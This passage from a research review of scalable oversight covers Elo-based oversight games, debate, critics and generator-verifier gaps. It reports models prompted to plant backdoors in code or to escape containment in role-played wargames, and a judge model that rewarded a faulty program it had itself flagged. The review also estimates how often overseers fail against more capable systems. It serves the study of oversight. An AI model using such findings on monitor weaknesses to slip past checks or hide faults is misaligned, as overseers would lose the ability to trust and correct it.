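- **Above g₂**, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and the rating is flat again.

They checked this shape on a counting game in which players add one to four to a running total and try to reach 21 first. Models wrote programs to play it, and the ratings were flat at first, then rose, then levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary parameters to decide whether the data justified the flat parts.

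The slope α determines how much a gap in general capability matters in a given game. Suppose an overseer and a system have equal game ratings, and developers then replace the system with one 400 points higher in general capability. If the system's game rating rises one point for each point of general capability, the overseer's chance of winning drops from 50% to 9.1%. If it rises a quarter of a point per point, the system leads by 100 points and the overseer has a 36% chance. If general capability makes no difference to the system's play, the chance stays at 50%.

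### Four games at a 400-point gap

The four games had very different slopes. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points above the starting overseer in general capability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve; debaters' ratings stay flat | 51.7% |
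| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group conversation | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | Both sides improve, systems faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-played scenario | Overseers improve; systems' ratings stay mostly flat | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues calculated these figures for nested oversight, not single games. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

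Adding steps can raise or lower the chance that oversight succeeds. In one example game, both slopes are 1 and the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, but the game favours overseers enough to make their game ratings equal. Overseeing the final system directly then succeeds half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and a 76% chance of winning it, so the chance of winning both steps is 58%. With two intermediate models, the overall chance falls to 56%, because the better odds at each step don't make up for the risk of failing at a third. The percentages in the table use the best number of steps for each game.

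Debate comes first in the table mostly because a judge who chose a side at random would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other three games. Debate's 51.7% is therefore barely better than chance.

The estimates also go beyond the data. The 14 models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines stay straight past the strongest model tested. For debate, those lines are based on 20 questions from TruthfulQA. Engels and colleagues found similar lines on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ greater capability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

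More capable debate judges earn higher ratings, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from these ratings whether debate helped them. A more capable judge knows more of the answers before the debate starts, so its rating would rise even if it learned nothing from the debate. The rating reflects how often the judge was right, without comparing that to its accuracy when answering directly.

In Backdoor Code, more capable systems won more often because more of their planted faults worked as intended. Working faults were no harder for overseers to notice when a more capable system had written them, so someone who saw only the slope might wrongly conclude that capable systems had become better at hiding faults.

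Real oversight differs from these games in further ways, several of which Engels and colleagues list. Their systems were prompted to deceive and had no training in it. The planted faults were often obvious to a human reader. Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like. Each step of nested oversight may also depend on errors in the previous one.

The more basic limit is that the Elo formula predicts the result from the difference between two ratings, regardless of the question. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, the capability gap was zero on every task, yet debate helped on tasks with hidden text and hurt on tasks without it. No single measure of that gap could have predicted both results. Slopes are still useful for comparing ways of running oversight on one task, because they indicate whether the next, more capable generation of models is likely to favour the overseer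 or the system, but the percentages are much less reliable as forecasts for a real task.

### A cooperative method for the weakest judges

If a weak judge cannot follow two opposing models, the models could try to settle the question between themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this idea from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models that have given different answers look for the premise or step that causes their disagreement. On each turn, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five turns, the judge reads the exchange and decides.

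The researchers used expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA and two other collections. They kept only the 620 questions that exactly one model in a pair answered correctly. The two pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
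|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Most of debate's apparent 30-point gain in accuracy over the judge alone could be achieved without any arguments. The judge alone chose from the full list of options, whereas a judge who saw two answers, one of them right, could score 50% by guessing. Debate did no better than guessing overall, and fell below 50% in seven of the twelve combinations of judge, dataset and model pair. Showing the judge each model's case separately, with no exchange between the models, worked better than debate for both pairs. It also beat disagreement resolution for the pair of GPT-4o and Claude.

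With the same pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the judges on each dataset by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues left the other pair out of this comparison because its judges did not differ enough in ability.

Disagreement resolution beats debate when the models' agreements are right more often than the judge's own choices between opposed models. A weak judge makes this condition easier to meet, which explains the pattern. Let q be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the two models remain opposed. Debaters never change sides, so accuracy with debate is about q. With disagreement resolution, let T be the share of questions on which the models agree on the right answer, W the share on which they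 agree on the wrong one, and D the share on which they stay opposed. A judge who accepts any agreement then has an accuracy of about T + Dq. Since T, W and D add up to 1, this exceeds q when T/(T + W) is greater than q.

The judges accepted 363 of 365 agreements for one pair and all 242 for the other. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, so the judge seldom had anything left to decide. The method therefore avoids the judge's weakness by relying on the models, which Jiang and colleagues assume are honest and competent. When they aren't, the judge offers almost no protection. On the hardest dataset, GPT-4o and Claude often persuaded each other to accept the wrong answer, and accuracy fell to about 38%, compared with 57% for the same two models consulted separately.

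The comparison by judge strength is also fragile. It uses only three judges and three datasets, so each average is based on very few results, and unaided accuracy on these questions is a poor way to rank judges. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini scored slightly lower than Gemma 3 4B when unaided (24.6% versus 26.2%) but much higher after debates between GPT-4o and Claude (63.9% versus 50.0%).

### Kind of gap or size of gap

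Of the two, the kind of gap better predicts whether debate will beat direct answering. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used the same strong model in every debate, yet for three of the four judges, debate did better relative to direct answering when the text was hidden from the judge than on closed questions. The fourth judge, GPT-3.5, gained from debate on both. A likely reason for the difference is that a program can verify a quotation but can't check whether the judge has understood an argument.

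One objection is that hidden text also leaves the judge more room to improve. A judge who has never seen a story starts near 50% accuracy, while a judge facing a closed question may already know the answer. The experiments do not separate these explanations. Comparing the two versions of GPQA comes closest to doing so, but the significance tests pool the tasks in each group, and the hidden GPQA document contains the explanation of the answer.

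The size of the gap between judge and debaters also matters, but a wider gap doesn't consistently help or hurt. On closed questions, debate lowered accuracy for the judge furthest below the debaters in capability and for the judge equal to them, and the only significant gain was for a judge in between. This fits the idea that a wider gap gives the judge more to learn until it can no longer follow the argument. Training may move that point, since GPT-3.5 needed fine-tuning before it gained anything from GPT-4o's debates on MMLU-Pro. In Kenton and colleagues' (2026) experiments training models with debate, an extra turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

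Results with newer models show that the width of the capability gap alone does little to predict whether debate will help a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with no text hidden from the judge. They estimated that the gap was widest for human judges and small open models, and narrowest for commercial models. If the width of the gap were decisive, people and small open models should have gained similarly, but people improved while most of the model judges made no comparable gain.

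Two commercial judges in that experiment started with almost the same accuracy but moved in opposite directions after reading the debates. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Neither general capability nor headroom distinguishes the two judges well. The critic-judge gap may be a better measure, since Elasky and colleagues found that it predicted where debate helped when the judge could see everything, while the judge's general ability did not.

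## Measuring whether checking is easier than solving

A judge who cannot solve a problem may still be able to check someone else's solution, and most oversight methods rely on this. The generator-verifier gap measures how much easier checking is than solving for a particular model. Elasky and colleagues found that the gap does not predict whether debate will help, but it does show when a model's unaided verdicts are useful.

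### Where the intuition comes from

To check a finished Sudoku grid, a reader only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. Filling in the grid takes longer, because a wrong guess may cause no visible conflict until many moves later. Complexity theory generalizes this contrast. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether the two classes are the same was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI results.

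Anyone who can check answers can also find them, given enough time, by proposing candidates and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the gap between checking and finding is the effort this search takes, and predicts an even wider gap for creative tasks.

The theory compares the best possible algorithms as problems grow without limit. A language model checking one answer of modest size may not follow the best algorithm. It may make mistakes applying a simple test, or solve the problem again and compare answers, which makes checking as hard as solving. Some questions have no quick test. A model can check who won a football match in 1987 only if it has memorized the result. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes easier checking as the usual finding for language models, but cites an exception from software testing, where models were better at writing test assertions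 than at identifying which of the assertions given to them were correct.

### Measuring the gap by selecting answers

Subtracting a model's solving accuracy from its checking accuracy can mislead, because guessing yields about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no verdicts but close to 0% on open questions. A model that solves 10% of problems and checks answers by flipping a coin would appear to be 40 points better at checking than at solving.

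Researchers therefore often measure what the verdicts are worth. A model answers each question many times and then gives a verdict on each answer. The experimenter compares the accuracy of the accepted answers with the accuracy of all of them. Let p be the share of answers that are right, T the true positive rate (the share of right answers that the model accepts) and F the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Then:

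Accuracy after selection = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Gap = accuracy after selection − p

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, and when checking them accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 66.7% of the 54 accepted answers are right. The gap between that and the original 40% is 26.7 points. The table adds four more invented cases.

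| Right before selection | Right answers accepted (T) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Right after selection | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 30% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 35.7% | 25.7 |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 84.7% | 74.7 |

The coin-flipper in the second row now has no gap, as it should. The verdicts in the third row are as good as those in the first, but the solver leaves less room for improvement. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the gap by the room for improvement, which gives 44% for the first row and 64% for the third.

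The last two rows show why the kind of mistake matters. The model that accepts every right answer makes fewer errors when right and wrong answers are equally common, but the stricter model is far better at selecting answers from a weak solver. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this asymmetry in *Verify to Amplify*, for reasoning checked one step at a time. If the verifier rejects a sound step, the solver can try again, but if the verifier accepts a faulty step, later steps build on the error. They prove that, under certain conditions, a trained verifier can make a solver reliable even when the solver has only a small chance of producing each correct step. The combined system's error rate depends mainly on how often the verifier accepts faulty steps. When a judge can only approve or reject one finished answer, the solver cannot try again.

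Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether the formula predicts real gains. They paired each of 12 solvers with each of 12 verifiers and let the solver try up to ten times, stopping when the verifier accepted an answer. The predicted gains tracked the actual ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three. The verifier's accuracy alone predicted the gains poorly. Both measures score only verdicts, not whether a model that detects a flaw can also explain it.

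### Mathematics, Sudoku and trivia

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurements. They used models not yet trained to follow instructions, sampled 128 answers per question, and had a model judge each answer once. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had no gap with nearly every way of asking for a verdict, though they solved some of the problems. In larger models, the gap as a share of the room for improvement grew with the computing power used in training, but only for some ways of asking, such as having the model reason and then give a score out of ten.

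The researchers also paired solvers with different verifiers. For a fixed solver, the gap grew as the verifier became more capable. It shrank when a more capable solver was paired with the same verifier, because the remaining errors were harder to detect. Scalable oversight needs small models to check large ones, but that pairing did not guarantee any gap.

Song and colleagues expected trivia to have no gap between checking and solving, since recognising a fact seems to require the same knowledge as recalling it. On *Natural Questions*, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% correctly, but selection never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point.

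The Sudoku results were less expected. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and selection added 17 percentage points, roughly tripling its accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Checking a grid is simple in principle, but the smaller models apparently could not do it reliably. Song and colleagues suggest, having seen the results, that models encounter plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku.

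Lu and colleagues later found a similar ranking of tasks with 37 models. Mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles gained more from selection than questions about science, society or common sense. They also found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check as they solve. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A small gap in a reasoning model can therefore mean that the model already used its checking skill while solving.

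Shared errors were another reason, since verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the solver's answers resembled their own. The gains were largest when solver and verifier came from different model families. A gap measured on a model's own answers may therefore understate how well the model would check a dissimilar system's answers.

### Harder problems, stronger solvers and better verifiers

A single figure for a task hides a good deal of variation between its questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions from college subjects, and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language, some of them in graduate-level science. They defined a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it.

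Verifiers accepted more right answers as problems became easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. When they rejected a right answer, it was often because they had tried to solve the problem themselves and failed. In one problem, two people each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. One moves a random ball to the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, another model found mistakes in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections.

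The solver's strength mostly affected how often verifiers caught wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If both solvers are right half the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 25 percentage points for the weaker solver and 3 for the stronger.

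Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect. When asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. Stronger models contradicted themselves less often and carried an early mistake through consistently, so their wrong solutions looked correct.

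Better solvers were generally better verifiers, but how much this mattered depended on difficulty:

- **Medium problems.** Accuracy at checking rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve such problems.
- **Hard problems.** In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. On knowledge and language problems, more capable verifiers did no better.
- **Easy problems.** Verifiers that could solve nearly all of them still differed by about ten points at checking, because some missed the subtler errors of strong solvers.

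On hard language problems, verifiers did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues explain this with the example of a verifier that gets a three-option question wrong and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every correct answer. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two incorrect options, it also accepts half of them, so its average accuracy on correct and wrong answers is 25%.

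Filtering answers with a verifier helped fairly weak solvers most. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Neither GPT-4o nor a much smaller verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, helped much on very easy problems, very hard problems or answers from strong solvers, so GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared in those cases.

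Most of these models are now old, but a 235-billion-parameter model and two reasoning models showed the same main patterns, though the reasoning models rejected more wrong answers as problems became easier. The results are discouraging for a weak judge of a strong system, because the system's errors are hard to detect and the judge often cannot solve the problems. Checking could be even harder in practice, because nobody had trained these solvers to persuade a verifier.

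### Facts that a model recognises but cannot recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, challenged the finding that factual questions have no gap between checking and solving. To control how often a model had seen each fact, they invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten paraphrases of each and trained eight open models on them. After every pass through the data, they asked each model for the answer and whether a proposed answer was correct.

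Models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. This gap appeared only at intermediate levels of exposure, because models could do neither with too little exposure and could usually do both with enough. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

Commercial models showed the same sequence on real data from 2002 to 2024. They reached the final stage earliest for share prices, which many sources repeat, later for basketball scores, and never fully for lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score 50% of the time, but accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If one person proposed the right score and another a wrong one, the model would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases, only the wrong one in about 2%, and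 both or neither in the rest.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because their models had already seen the relevant facts often enough. That explanation fits poorly with a model that answered only 41% of the questions, unless most of the facts were either very familiar or almost unknown to it. The studies also differed in the wrong answers they used. Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, and a model presumably finds its own mistakes plausible, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers themselves. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this choice matters, since "Banana" is easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. Their set-up is closer to that of a judge assessing another system, but a capable system's mistakes are more likely to be plausible ones, like "London".

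Retraining also updated the models' recall more fully than their recognition. After training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked for it but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, so they would approve outdated answers if used as judges.

### Asking the judge to solve the task first

If verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem themselves, their own solutions should predict where their verdicts will be wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested this on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches, and a search kept the highest-scoring ones. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge model's rating. After 96 programs, Gozel counted how many had scored highly but failed hidden tests.

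One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The winning programs also merged intervals that did not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4, and no visible test covered this case. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another were wrong but scored highly. In one verdict, Opus identified the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 let through only 4 of 96.

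Gozel also asked each judge to write the program itself, three times per task, and ran the programs against the hidden tests. Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts, and Opus solved it in one of three. In total, the attempts cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus.

The same probe helped explain when a common-sense defence would work. Gozel had Opus commit to its own solution before seeing any others, then score programs by comparing them with it. On the interval task, where Opus's solution was correct, this cut the number of wrong programs with high scores to zero in both runs. On a second task, reading durations from text, neither judge produced a correct program in any of its three attempts. The defence raised the number of wrong programs with high scores from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other, because Opus was comparing programs with its own incorrect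 solution.

This is very little evidence. On two of the four tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so no judge could be fooled. The contrast between the judges comes from the interval task alone, where Haiku had one run under the ordinary scoring. If the four successes in six attempts had been distributed at random, there would have been a one-in-five chance of Haiku having three of them. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, although she has published the tests and run records.

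The probe also works only on tasks that have hidden tests or some other answer key. A developer could run it on similar tasks that have one, but a judge that solves those may still fail on the task that matters. For example, Opus is more capable than Haiku overall but did worse on one short function.

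## Predicting when a critic helps on code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues tested critics on code and logic, with nothing hidden from the judge. The critic helped a weaker judge in only three of five model pairings, the ones in which it was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Every critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough to make a critic useful.

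### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why. Both then make two further speeches. A weaker model, the judge, sees the question, the answer and the whole exchange, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The main baseline, open consultancy, has no critic. In two shorter formats, the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first message.

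The code questions were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic questions were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few examples of grids transformed by an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Debate's gain over open consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
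|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example itself, and the judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs. It rejected one correct program for a supposed indexing error that the previous line of code prevented. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better under consultancy and about the same under debate, so the gain halved to 7.3 points. The two null results don't rule out small gains, because the experiment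 could not reliably detect gains smaller than three to five points.

In the three pairings that gained, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. They accepted 7 to 10 fewer per 100 questions than with consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat the mistake. More text from the stronger model did not have the same effect. On code, when Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own answer, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got 5.6 points worse.

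### The critic's lead over the judge

The generator-verifier gap here is the critic's accuracy at labelling answers minus the debater's solve rate. A critic that agreed with every answer would have an accuracy equal to the solve rate, so its gap would be zero. All five critics have a positive gap. The critic-judge gap is in points of macro-F1. The critics' scores and both gaps in this table are calculated from the published counts and judge scores.

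| Debaters and judge | Generator-verifier gap | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer alone | Critic-judge gap | Gain from the critic's first message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +16 | 0.856 | 0.661 | +19.5 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +28 | 0.898 | 0.719 | +17.9 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +18 | 0.741 | 0.621 | +12.0 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +11 | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
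| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +12 | 0.731 | 0.789 | −5.8 | −1.6 |

Every pairing had a generator-verifier gap, so a developer could not have used the presence of a gap to predict which pairings would benefit. The size of the gap was more useful. The three pairings that gained had gaps of 16 points or more, and the other two had gaps of 11 and 12, so a threshold between 12 and 16 would also have sorted all five correctly. The critic-judge gap not only sorts the pairings but also ranks them in the same order as their gains from the critic's first message, and it is close to the size of most of those gains.

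Better evidence comes from a rerun in which only the judge changed. Elasky and colleagues kept the code debates between copies of Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the 35B judge with another copy of the 122B model. The new judge scored 0.801 from the answer alone, up from 0.661. Adding the critic's first message raised that to 0.847, almost exactly what the 35B judge had reached with the message. The critic's lead over the judge shrank from about 19 points to 5, and the gain from the critic's message fell from 18.5 points to 4.6.

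Both judges ended up close to the critic's own score of 0.856, which explains why the critic-judge gap predicts the gain so well. If a judge always adopted the critic's verdict, its gain would exactly equal the gap. The rule therefore shows little more than that a judge improves by following a better classifier. A developer could have obtained nearly the same labels by using the critic's verdicts without the judge. Adding the judge is useful only if it catches the critic's mistakes, which depends on how it uses the critic's output.

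### Checking the critic or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues therefore propose a second condition, that the judge must check whether an objection is true rather than just summarise it. To measure this, they had a Claude Opus model read transcripts and fill in a questionnaire about each verdict, including whether the judge had done any derivation of its own. The figures below are the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

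| Judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

One code problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program ruled out totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from attaching every other node directly to the root. Judging the answer alone, Qwen3.5-35B retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, found that no three-node tree has a total below 5, and rejected the program. The judge had to confirm one bound and trace one small input, and Elasky and colleagues stress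 that it did not need to be an expert programmer to do this.

In a gpt-oss debate, the critic also found a real fault, but the judge dismissed it. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but wrongly gave the program's output as 0. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence after drawing up a table in which it handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program had no such special case, and running it or tracing three lines would have shown that its answer was wrong.

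How easily a critic can mislead also depends on the task. Critics wrongly objected to right answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates but in at most 1.7% of logic debates. The researchers attribute this to how the claims can be checked: a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that isn't running it, whereas a false rule for a grid puzzle can be compared with several worked examples. In one code debate, the critic left out a step that updates a counter and concluded that a correct program printed −1. It repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the omission.

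The evidence is weaker for the checking condition than for the critic-judge gap. A single model filled in the questionnaires, and no human checked its answers. The two conditions were either both met or both unmet in all five pairings, so the experiment cannot show that both are necessary. The gpt-oss judge also performed about as well when it checked less. Its checking rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, but its macro-F1 stayed between 0.77 and 0.79 in every format.

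In a June 2026 update to their post, Elasky and colleagues compared the judges' recall (the share of a class of answers that a judge labels correctly) when the critic was right and when it was wrong. When the critic was wrong, recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen pairing, by 0.34 for gpt-oss, and by 0.25 for the smaller Qwen pairing. They concluded that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's superior judgement, and that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping" it.

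That reading goes somewhat too far, because a judge that only copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, and none of the three came near that. Part of the fall in recall must reflect difficulty, since questions the critic gets wrong tend to be hard for a weaker judge of the same family. Still, recall fell most in a pairing whose judge had done its own working in 97–98% of correct verdicts with a critic present. Those rates leave out incorrect verdicts, and the working a judge writes down may not be what decided its verdict. A direct test would give a judge sound and false objections to comparable answers and count how often it could tell them apart.

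One suggested remedy is to have the judge answer the question before it sees the proposed answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends this for any judge whose verdicts serve as rewards, and argues that a larger or more varied panel of judges is no substitute. In Gozel's tests, the remedy made verdicts worse when the judge's own solution was wrong, so it is least reliable for a weak judge facing hard problems.

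### Why rebuttals changed so little

The critic's first message accounted for all of debate's advantage. In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. If the first message contains a checkable objection and the judge acts on it, the later speeches mostly repeat that objection. Repeating it seldom helps if the judge ignored it the first time.

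Rebuttals did not correct the critics' own mistakes very well either. In one logic debate, an Opus critic worked out the right grid, misread a 6 in the proposer's identical grid as a 7, and objected. The proposer quoted the row back, but the critic still insisted on the 7. Later speeches did change verdicts by the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its error rate barely changed.

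The researchers estimate that leaving out the rebuttals and judging the logic puzzles after a single critique cut the cost from $184 to $91 with the Opus models, and from $59 to $15 with the Gemini models. The result applies to labelling answers with fixed models, not to training, where Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that an extra turn helped a weak judge.

### An audit on two pairings

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on the kind of task in question before paying for debates. Their advice amounts to this procedure:

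1. Collect a sample of the proposer's answers and establish which are right.
2. Have the judge label each answer without help, and score its verdicts.
3. Have the critic agree or disagree with each answer, and score its verdicts in the same way.
4. Run short debates on the sample and read whether the judge checks the critic's claims.
5. Use the critic only if it clearly outscores the judge and the judge checks what it is told.

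Their published counts are enough to run the audit on two of the code pairings, with the whole set of problems as the sample. The table gives verdicts per 100 answers.

| Who gives the verdict | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B as critic | 70.2 | 7.2 | 19.2 | 3.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-35B as unaided judge | 69.0 | 17.0 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
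| gpt-oss-120B as critic | 64.7 | 17.3 | 15.1 | 3.0 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20B as unaided judge | 64.0 | 13.0 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

For the Qwen critic, F1 is 0.93 on right answers (140.4/151.1) and 0.78 on wrong ones (38.4/49.1), for an average of 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the unaided judge. The critic catches about twice as many wrong answers as the judge and rejects slightly fewer right ones. The judge also works through the problem itself in nearly every correct verdict. The audit therefore supports using a critic, and a single critique is enough.

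The gpt-oss critic fails at the third step. With this critic, the judge accepts 17.3 wrong answers per 100, compared with 13.0 when working alone, and scores lower on both measures. The transcripts show that the judge checks far less when a critic is present. The audit's recommendation in this case is to give the judge the answer alone, which fits the finding that debate produced no gain for this pairing.

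With a small sample, a developer can detect only a large lead. On the 120 logic puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini pairing's gain ran from 6 to 23 points. About a hundred labelled answers might therefore be enough to detect a lead as large as that of Qwen's critic, but would not be enough to detect a lead of five points. The developer also needs an answer key for the sample.

Faulty labels can make a good critic look harmful. *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one coding condition where two proposers debated each other, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers, compared with 39% under consultancy and 30% when it saw only the answers. The later paper attributes much of this to the benchmark.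 One task asked for a series covering an inclusive range of dates, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, so all three were marked wrong. An automated review found problems of some kind in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. Bad tests can't explain all the negative results, though, because debate also did worse than consultancy in some conditions on logic puzzles.

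### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

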